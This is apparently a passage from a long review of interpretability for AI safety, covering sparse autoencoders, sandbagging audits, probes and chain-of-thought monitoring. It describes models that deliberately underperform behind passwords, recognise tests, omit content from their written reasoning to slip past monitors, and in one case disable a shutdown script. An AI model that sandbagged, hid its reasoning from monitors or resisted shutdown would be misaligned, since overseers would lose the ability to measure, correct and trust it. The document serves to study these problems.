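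Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. On an automated test of how readable the features were, these restricted versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. One of the restricted versions could still turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it had some room to learn. Even so, a researcher cannot conclude that a list contains the model's real features just because it is readable and its entries affect behaviour.

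### What a nearly complete list is worth

Suppose a model has 20 features that bear on some danger, and a method finds each of them with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one audit in five would miss at least one.

| Chance of finding each feature | Chance of finding all 20 | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
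| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

To have a 99% chance of finding all 20, the method would need about a 99.95% chance of finding each one. At the 60% rate that Templeton and colleagues reported for London boroughs, the chance of finding all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, since a method that misses one rare feature is likely to miss others like it. But this makes little difference to the example. If the method has a 99% chance of finding each feature, its chance of finding all 20 is between 80%, if it never misses more than one, and 99%, if it finds either all of them or none. The assumed 99% chance per feature is more doubtful. No one has shown that a method finds the features of a large model at anything like that rate, and an auditor who had found 19 would not know that there was a twentieth.

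One missing feature may not matter to an auditor who only wants a warning. If a dangerous circuit uses several features, any of the others might lead the auditor to it. The omission matters when a developer wants to claim that no such circuit exists, because one might depend on the missing feature.

### Recognising the dangerous entries

An auditor with a complete list would still have to rely on the labels that researchers give to features. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to check whether the expected concept was present when a feature was active. They found it harder to check whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present. If a feature for biological weapons stayed inactive on half of the relevant texts, an auditor who relied on it would miss those texts.

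Elhage and colleagues also wanted "feature" to include properties that people do not understand. A model that predicts how proteins fold might represent an important chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. An auditor could find that feature and not know what it represented.

A dangerous capability may also have no single feature that represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. A model might similarly carry out a cyberattack using features for network connections, passwords and error messages. Any competent programming assistant needs these features, so an auditor looking for individually suspicious ones would overlook them all.

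That leaves the circuits, which are supposed to show how the model uses its features. Researchers can sometimes trace a circuit for one prompt, as they did for the capital of Texas. The claim in Elhage and colleagues' footnote, that the deception features play no part in certain circuits on any input, is much stronger. Templeton and colleagues list further obstacles, including features that may be in superposition across attention heads. They examined some of the features that influenced particular answers, but said that a satisfactory account of the dangerous features would probably require understanding their circuits.

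### Google DeepMind's negative results

An incomplete list might still be useful, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, as well as on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. They expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training prompts.

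An ordinary probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC of about 0.999. The autoencoder's best single feature could not separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

This is a problem for enumerative safety as well as for building detectors. A simple classifier could detect harmful intent from the model's activations almost perfectly, yet no single feature on the list captured it well. An auditor checking the list entry by entry might not have realised that the model represented harmful intent at all.

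Smith and colleagues could not tell why this happened. People may define harmful intent too loosely for it to be a simple combination of a few concepts, although that would make the ordinary probe's success surprising. The autoencoder may also have missed the necessary directions. Some evidence supports this second explanation. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower in AUC on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

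The team did find one good use for the features, which was spotting a flaw in an early dataset. All the questions were in the harmless half, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

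Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions on a wide variety of datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes gave better results on one dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods produced no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find the kind of fault the DeepMind team had found in its data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard enough for a good alternative, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

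### Finding things nobody was looking for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these were the wrong tests. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper (*Position* (2025)), distinguishes between acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, and discovering an unknown one. The DeepMind team also came to draw this distinction. The paper suggests using autoencoders to find unexpected sources of bias in a model, or patterns in medical records that predict patients' health.

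Templeton and colleagues defend the method well with an example from their own work. They told Sonnet to forget a word, and its answer falsely claimed that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. When they increased the feature's activation, the output included the word and an explanation that the model could not really forget it. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active, so they would have been unlikely to train a probe for it in advance.

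But enumerative safety requires a list of dangers that is known to be nearly complete, and a method can make discoveries without providing one. An auditor who finds five unexpected dangers has learned something valuable about the model, but can't conclude that there are no others. Discoveries also need to be compared with what simpler methods would have found. In the 2025 audit, ordinary semantic search led the researchers to the same documents as their autoencoder.

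The more recent natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 describe activations in ordinary prose, so they do not depend on a fixed dictionary. However, each description covers one activation on one input, and no number of them adds up to a list of everything the model can represent. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a good network already have one main job, researchers could come close to the easy case that Elhage and colleagues described, in which they list the features by listing the neurons. They would still have to account for the few neurons that he could not explain.

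### Asking the model to do it

Developers can measure a model's abilities more directly with a capability evaluation, in which testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and count how many it completes. Success proves that the model has the ability, whatever researchers find among its features. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted the model poorly, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

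Fine-tuning can help separate these cases. Testers train the model briefly on correct answers and then test it again. A few examples cannot teach a difficult skill from nothing, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with behavioural tests and white-box methods. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide any ability, though the team had given some of them unusual behaviours. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

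In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. One of these three was a copy of a small open model with extra layers that did nothing but make it look bigger. The investigators therefore expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

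Probes were arguably the best method in this phase. Across many tests, they gave high deception scores to the sandbagger that the investigators missed. But they also responded to harmless habits in other models, such as using double negatives, and the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on their scores. The probes did not work properly on the other sandbagger.

In the second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test was enough to expose the sandbagger they had missed. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that this would also have worked on the other sandbagger, where the investigators had run out of time. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because some models that were not sandbagging also improved after the training.

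Those false alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is. If brief training raises a model's score, the developer should judge the danger by the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for now to remove sandbagging, though it can't reliably detect sandbagging. The training might have strengthened DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left open the possibility that the model was sandbagging.

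The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They found some suspicious features, but could not say whether these would have helped the investigators or led them to wrongly flag more models. The experiment was too small to establish any method's detection rate, since it involved only one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from a practice round. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually easy to expose, because the researchers had trained them to respond to a password. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might resist the training used to expose it.

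Fine-tuning also requires testers to know which ability they are looking for. A demonstration from one test did not always restore performance on another, and it failed when the model was underperforming on only a few selected tasks. Testers therefore need a correct example of the ability they suspect, which they will not have if nobody has thought of that ability or nobody can yet do the task. Even an incomplete feature list can help testers think of abilities they had missed. If they found an unexpected feature for a class of toxins, they would know to test whether the model could make them, though the feature alone would not show that it could.

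## Whether these goals require mechanistic methods

When researchers exposed a sandbagging model by training it on one correct demonstration, they did not need to understand how the model worked. Nor did they need to when an ordinary semantic search led them to the planted documents about reward models. Even so, many people in the field believe that the newer safety goals require mechanistic methods. They could mean any of these claims:

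- Nothing else could achieve the goals even in principle, with unlimited time and computing power.
- Other methods could achieve them, but mechanistic methods work better with the resources developers actually have.
- Mechanistic methods catch some problems that other methods miss, so they add something even if they catch fewer problems overall.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Google DeepMind found that an ordinary probe detected harmful intent better than features from a sparse autoencoder did. That is evidence about which method works best in practice, but the features might still have caught something that the probe missed.

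### The argument for need

Amodei and Olah both argue for looking inside models, and their reasons amount to an argument with three premises:

1. The newer goals concern either a model's internals or its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. The behaviour that people have observed settles neither of these.
3. A mechanistic account would settle both, and nothing else would.

The opening premise is broadly right, although its claim about internals is easy to overstate. Marks and colleagues define a hidden objective without requiring it to appear anywhere inside the model, so auditors who use their definition mainly want to know how the model will act in situations they have not tested.

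Santos-Grueiro's argument about models that recognise tests supports the premise about observed behaviour. Testing real models is still worthwhile because they make mistakes, but the results are rarely conclusive.

The last premise is false if it means that no other method could work even in principle. A language model accepts a finite number of prompts of any given length. A tester with unlimited time could run them all, as Gross and colleagues did with their small models, and would then know how the model behaves without knowing why. A deceptive model could not hold back bad behaviour until after the test, because the test would already have included every later prompt. Two models with the same outputs for every possible input would be equally dangerous to use, whatever their internals, though they might respond differently to further training.

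Complete access to a model's parameters might not be enough either. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, an essay in defence of the field, accepts that in general it is probably impossible to distinguish deception from harmless randomness by examining a network's parameters, because cryptography can conceal what a program does much as it conceals a message. But the essay argues that trained networks are a special class. Training has to be able to find the algorithms they use, and such algorithms are unlikely to be so thoroughly scrambled. This is a reasonable hope for objectives that arise in training, but it is less reassuring about backdoors, which an attacker could design to be unreadable.

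### Evidence that requires no mechanism

Auditors have several ways to do more than observe a model's ordinary behaviour without explaining how it computes. One is to read its activations, or to steer them, as Anthropic's researchers did to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple and boring technique that works.

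Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about how people keep track of what AI systems do. Their paper, *Loss of Oversight*, reports that developers have started to use probes in some products, but that more advanced white-box techniques remain experimental.

Researchers might not need mechanistic methods to find problems nobody has thought of, either. A probe detects only the property they trained it to detect, but Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder, without tracing any mechanism, helped an agent find a planted objective that nobody had described to the agent.

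Training data is another source of evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the cause was in its training data. But outside auditors seldom have access to a developer's data, and the data may not contain the cause. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might acquire an aim that no training document describes.

Developers can also change a model and observe how it behaves. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) suggests training a model to be more forthcoming, or giving it misleading beliefs that can be used to trick it. For example, testers might convince a model that nobody monitors a certain server and then watch what it does there. These methods require access to the model's parameters but no understanding of them.

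Many of the experts whom AISI interviewed thought that training models to be honest about their own behaviour could become a central part of oversight. They disagreed about whether this honesty would carry over from training to real use. If a model has learned that confessing earns rewards in training, it may confess only when it classifies its situation as training. Observing more confessions in training cannot rule this out, so fine-tuning does not entirely avoid the problem that motivates the argument for needing mechanistic methods.

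### Snouts and fur

Olah argues against settling for probes because people who search a network for something they expect to find will often find evidence of it, even if they are wrong. His example is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such networks reliably contain a detector for dog heads. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, but none for a whole dog head.

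A researcher who trains a probe on that earlier layer will nevertheless get a good dog-head detector. If s, f and e are the strengths of the snout, fur and eye features, the probe can learn to calculate

σ(w₁s + w₂f + w₃e + b)

which is high when all three are present. Photographs that contain all three usually show a dog, so the probe will score well on new photographs from the same collection. The researcher might then conclude that the layer represents dog heads, when only the probe has combined the parts.

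The difference would show up on unusual pictures. If a picture has a snout in one corner, an eye in another and fur in between, the probe might detect a dog head, while the network's own detector, which can account for how the parts fit together, might not.

Switching off the probe's direction may not reveal that the earlier layer lacks a dog-head feature. The next layer builds its dog-head detector from the earlier layer's snout and fur features, so removing those would make the network worse at recognising dogs, just as removing a real dog-head feature would. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would have to vary the snout and fur features separately or trace how they connect to the next layer, and both are mechanistic methods.

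The same thing could happen with deception. A model might have separate features for false statements, suspicious listeners and secrets, and a probe trained on scenes containing all three would appear to detect deception. It might flag a spy novel but miss a salesman who misleads a customer using only true statements. Von Klinski and colleagues found something similar in real probes, which apparently tracked obedience as well as truth.

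This is a good argument against treating a probe's accuracy as proof of what a model represents, but a weaker one against using probes as alarms. Someone who only wants to know when a dog enters the garden can use a detector of snouts and fur, provided they have tested it on the animals that are likely to visit. The detector becomes less reliable when conditions change or when its target has a reason to avoid detection.

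Olah does not expect researchers to do all their work at the level of circuits. He compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely use directly but can return to when they need to check a claim. Programmers likewise write in high-level languages, although computers run simple machine instructions. On this view, safety researchers need mechanistic methods mainly to settle doubts about their other methods.

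Mechanistic interpretability is a less secure fallback than the comparison suggests. Olah writes that it lets researchers "truly determine whether statements are true", but researchers have proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same task, and many circuits fail when a verifier checks them. Olah also says that rigorous statements about small circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole model's behavior. He thinks researchers could build the broader statements from the narrow ones with enough effort, but they have not done so for a large language model.

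### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute

Until recently, auditors could often learn more from a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, than from its activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They called this method promising but imperfect, and said future changes to models might undermine it.

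Monitoring works best on tasks too difficult for a model to do without writing down the steps. A plan to cause harm would then probably leave some trace in the text. The method becomes less reliable if models learn to do more of the work in their activations, or if they learn to control what they write, because they could then leave out what a monitor would flag.

In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their chains of thought. By December the evidence was less reassuring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of new models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models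 monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The study does not show how often models do this without being told to.

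OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, looks for the causes. The researchers measured how well models performed without written reasoning and how well they could control it. One thing that improved performance without written reasoning was better prediction of text in the first stage of training, which researchers measure as perplexity:

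perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more without writing anything down, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could each increase a model's control over its reasoning.

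Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers cannot easily avoid this, because lower perplexity is one of their goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the connection and asks all leading laboratories to publish figures for their own models.

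The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning C is informative about its output Y. They measure this by mutual information, which is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The training does not use a monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to satisfy one. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. They have not shown that it would work on a capable model with an aim of its own to protect, which could write reasoning that predicts its answer well and still leave out why it chose that answer.

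When a model's reasoning is less informative, the case for looking inside the model is stronger, but that case supports probes at least as much as mechanistic methods. Lindsey cites less informative reasoning as a reason to improve white-box monitoring, by which he means inspecting activations directly. *Loss of Oversight* calls white-box methods a promising backstop, but says they are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

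Mechanistic methods may be more useful after something has gone wrong. A probe can show that a model was representing a forbidden action at some point, but investigators may also want to know what led the model to take it. If the model did not write out its reasoning, they would have to reconstruct the steps from its activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced a model's reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This could become much more important if developers adopt designs in which all reasoning happens in hidden internal states. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. They also disagree about whether developers could prevent harm by monitoring models' actions and blocking suspicious ones, without knowing how the models reason.

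### High reliability and independent evidence

In a 2025 post, Nanda says he does not expect current research to produce a highly reliable way to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, with or without interpretability. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers have no record of a model's true thoughts to check the results against. It is also hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could get around behavioural methods too.

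He thinks people have applied an "isolated demand for rigor" to behavioural methods, rejecting them because they don't provide certainty and then turning to interpretability, which doesn't provide it either. This is a good objection to the argument that mechanistic methods are needed, because the inability of behavioural evidence to rule out a hidden objective doesn't show that another method can.

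Nanda still supports interpretability research as one layer in a set of defences. How much a layer adds depends on which problems it catches. In the earlier example, a method that detects 80% of hidden objectives found none in a model, which raised the odds that the model had none from 9:1 to 45:1. Suppose that method was a behavioural audit, and the auditors then try a white-box method that also gives no false alarms and finds nothing.

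| What the white-box method detects | Hidden objectives that both methods miss | Odds after both clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, exactly the ones the behavioural audit detects | 20% | 45 to 1 |
| 50%, independently of the behavioural audit | 10% | 90 to 1 |
| 10%, all of them ones the behavioural audit misses | 10% | 90 to 1 |

The method with the lowest detection rate doubles the odds, while the one with the highest rate adds nothing. A white-box tool could therefore be worth using even if it performs worse than a behavioural one.

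Some evidence suggests that white-box tools catch different things from black-box tools. In the sandbagging game, probes gave high scores to a model that the investigators had cleared. On several safety evaluations, Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed awareness of being tested, although its output never mentioned it. But both examples come from reading activations, and there is much less evidence that explaining a mechanism catches problems that reading activations would miss.

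White-box evidence of a problem may not be enough to persuade people to act, either. A commenter on Nanda's post doubts that anyone could convince others they had found a deceptive AI without behavioural evidence. A developer deciding whether to cancel a release might well want to see the model do something wrong. Testers could still use a white-box finding to decide which behaviour to look for.

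### Whether the research is worth its cost

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without interpretability, especially when countering deceptive alignment. He also says that researchers have mostly used interpretability to explain things after the fact and seldom to make predictions, and that successful interpretability research might speed up the development of more capable AI.

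Later results support part of this, since simpler methods beat white-box tools in several comparisons. Natural-language autoencoders are an exception when auditors cannot search the training data. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Segerie that people can hardly imagine in advance what a big breakthrough will make possible. A commenter later gave Google DeepMind's team a similar reply.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a milder doubt, that AI is an engineering field where results matter more than understanding. It accepts that researchers might reasonably put off analysis to concentrate on building better models, but adds that they should hope someone else is doing it.

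Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 paper on problems in machine-learning safety, has since become a prominent critic of mechanistic methods. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather. Meteorologists study large-scale patterns rather than follow every molecule, because they can predict more that way in a system with so many interacting parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep most of their abilities when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts explain less than how they are organised.

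Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that leading models are too large for a short explanation to capture fully. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model. Any explanation short enough to understand must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The experiments with compact proofs fit this argument, since shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

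The argument applies most strongly to explanations of everything a model does. Auditors usually want to establish something narrower, which can often be explained briefly even when the system is huge. An engineer can explain in a sentence why a valve locked shut will stop the flow of fuel, without describing the rest of the factory. No one yet knows whether large models contain a comparable mechanism for stopping deception.

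The article's other main argument is based on the field's record. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

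Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They say researchers have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. Representation engineering reads and changes activations without explaining the mechanism, so in the terms used here, they reject the need for mechanistic methods but not for white-box ones.

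One reader of the article replied that the two approaches are not so separate. In a small model trained on the writings of Marcus Aurelius, 13 of the 15 features the reader studied made little difference when removed. Removing some groups of features that tended to be active together had a much larger effect than removing any single feature. A researcher who starts with small parts may therefore end up studying the kind of patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

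*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability against behavioural methods, arguing that researchers then keep work that beats the simpler methods and drop work that produces more understanding. It says natural-language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. This is a fair warning to laboratories that want to do basic science, but comparison with simpler methods is still the right test for a developer choosing tools for an audit next month.

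### What philosophers add

Some philosophers think the need for mechanistic methods follows from what an explanation is. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that most research on explainable AI explains small pieces of a system separately, which does not show how the system works as a whole. They believe society needs that overall understanding for aims such as safety. They recommend studying AI as biologists study organisms, by combining several strategies to work out what the parts do and how they are organised.

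Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that people know only through its inputs and outputs to an oracle. If an oracle has usually been right, people have some reason to believe its next prediction, but that reason comes only from its record. A mechanistic explanation would let them judge the steps that led to the prediction. Such an explanation must describe real parts of the model, connect cause to effect without gaps, and make falsifiable predictions.

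They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. For example, one program could add 17 and 25 by adding the digits in columns, and another by looking up the answer in a table. Each would be a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but to predict what would happen with larger numbers, someone would need to know which program they had.

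This is a strong reason to want to understand a model's mechanisms when it faces new conditions, but it does not show that every safety decision depends on understanding them. Nanda's team found out why Gemini disabled a shutdown script, and corrected the behaviour, without any mechanistic work. Kästner and Crook are probably right that such piecemeal work does not amount to understanding the whole system, but developers can sometimes fix a fault without that understanding.

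Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need only a rough explanation, while a guarantee about a critical system may require a very precise one. By this standard, the case for mechanistic methods is strongest for worst-case assurance and weakest for routine monitoring.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see other limits to mechanistic explanations too. These explanations cover the model, but people use systems that may combine a model with search tools, stored memories or other models. A group of AI agents might also behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying one of them. Finally, models may use concepts that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism expresses the hope that such concepts are rare, but they present it as an unproved conjecture. If it is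 wrong, some safety goals might require mechanistic explanations that no person could follow.

### Older goals when someone is hiding something

The older and newer goals differ less than the argument that mechanistic methods are needed suggests, because someone can deceive the users of an ordinary classifier too. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers whose discrimination two popular explanation methods failed to reveal. Both methods make many small changes to a person's record and measure how the prediction changes, without looking inside the classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the results, while SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

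The altered records often do not resemble real people. The researchers used this to build a classifier e with two rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

In one experiment, researchers built a model with two rules: a racist rule that predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend using only race, and a harmless one that used an irrelevant feature they had added to the data. A separate classifier applied the racist rule to real defendants and mostly applied the harmless one when the explanation methods LIME and SHAP tested the model. LIME's explanations therefore pointed to the irrelevant feature. SHAP was harder to fool, but its explanations also often failed to show the importance of race.

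A classifier built to appear fair when tested poses much the same problem as a language model that behaves well when it recognises a test, except that the people who built the classifier are the ones deceiving the inspector. An inspector who could read the program would see that it has one rule for tests and another for ordinary use. Assessing fairness can therefore require access to a system's internals when someone is concealing how it works.

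Even in this case, better behavioural tests might be enough. The classifier discriminates against real people, so an inspector with enough real records could compare its predictions for defendants who were alike except for their race. The inspector would have to know to check for race, which is usually clear from anti-discrimination law. Auditors looking for an unknown objective in a language model have no comparable guide to what they should check.

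Trust in an ordinary tool often requires even less. A machine that sorts mail by postal code, one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, needs no explanation, and there is no reason to suspect that it works well only during inspections. But the researchers in the pneumonia project needed a readable model to discover the asthma rule. Their goal was an old one, yet it required a more demanding method than many safety tests do.

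The method a goal requires therefore depends less on the goal's age than on whether someone, or the model itself, may be hiding something, and whether the available tests resemble real use. For each goal, the table gives the least demanding grade of method that could serve it in favourable conditions, and the circumstances that call for a more demanding one. Fine-tuning and searches of training data fall outside the three grades, but they can often replace a more demanding method.

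| Goal | Least demanding grade that could serve it | When people need more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a tool's accuracy | Behavioural: test scores and a long record of use | Mistakes are serious and the tests share a flaw with the training data |
| Causality | Behavioural: seeing which inputs change a prediction, then running experiments | Scientists want to find patterns they have not thought to test |
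| Transferability | Behavioural: tests under the new conditions | Nobody knows what the new conditions will be, or the model relies on an unsuspected shortcut |
| Informativeness | Behavioural: showing a doctor similar past cases | The user needs to know how the model reached its answer |
| Fairness | Behavioural: comparing decisions about similar people | Someone has concealed how the system works and realistic tests are unavailable |
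| Finding a hidden objective | Behavioural: varied prompts and careful reading of transcripts | The model conceals the objective in everything it writes, which calls for at least activation-reading |
| Ruling out a hidden objective | Probably mechanistic, though no method can yet do it for a large model | Even a full account of the model might miss an objective that arises only in a larger system |
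| Limiting the rate of rare failures | Behavioural: many independent tests that resemble real use | The failures are too rare to appear in tests, or use will change |
| Worst-case assurance | Behavioural, if testers can try every input; otherwise a white-box proof, with or without a readable explanation | The model is too large for existing proofs, as all leading language models are |
| Measuring a suspected dangerous capability | Behavioural: capability tests, with fine-tuning in case the model is sandbagging | Testers have no correct demonstration to train on |
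| Listing every dangerous capability | Probably mechanistic, since a list of features does not show how the model combines them | No method can yet show that its list is complete |
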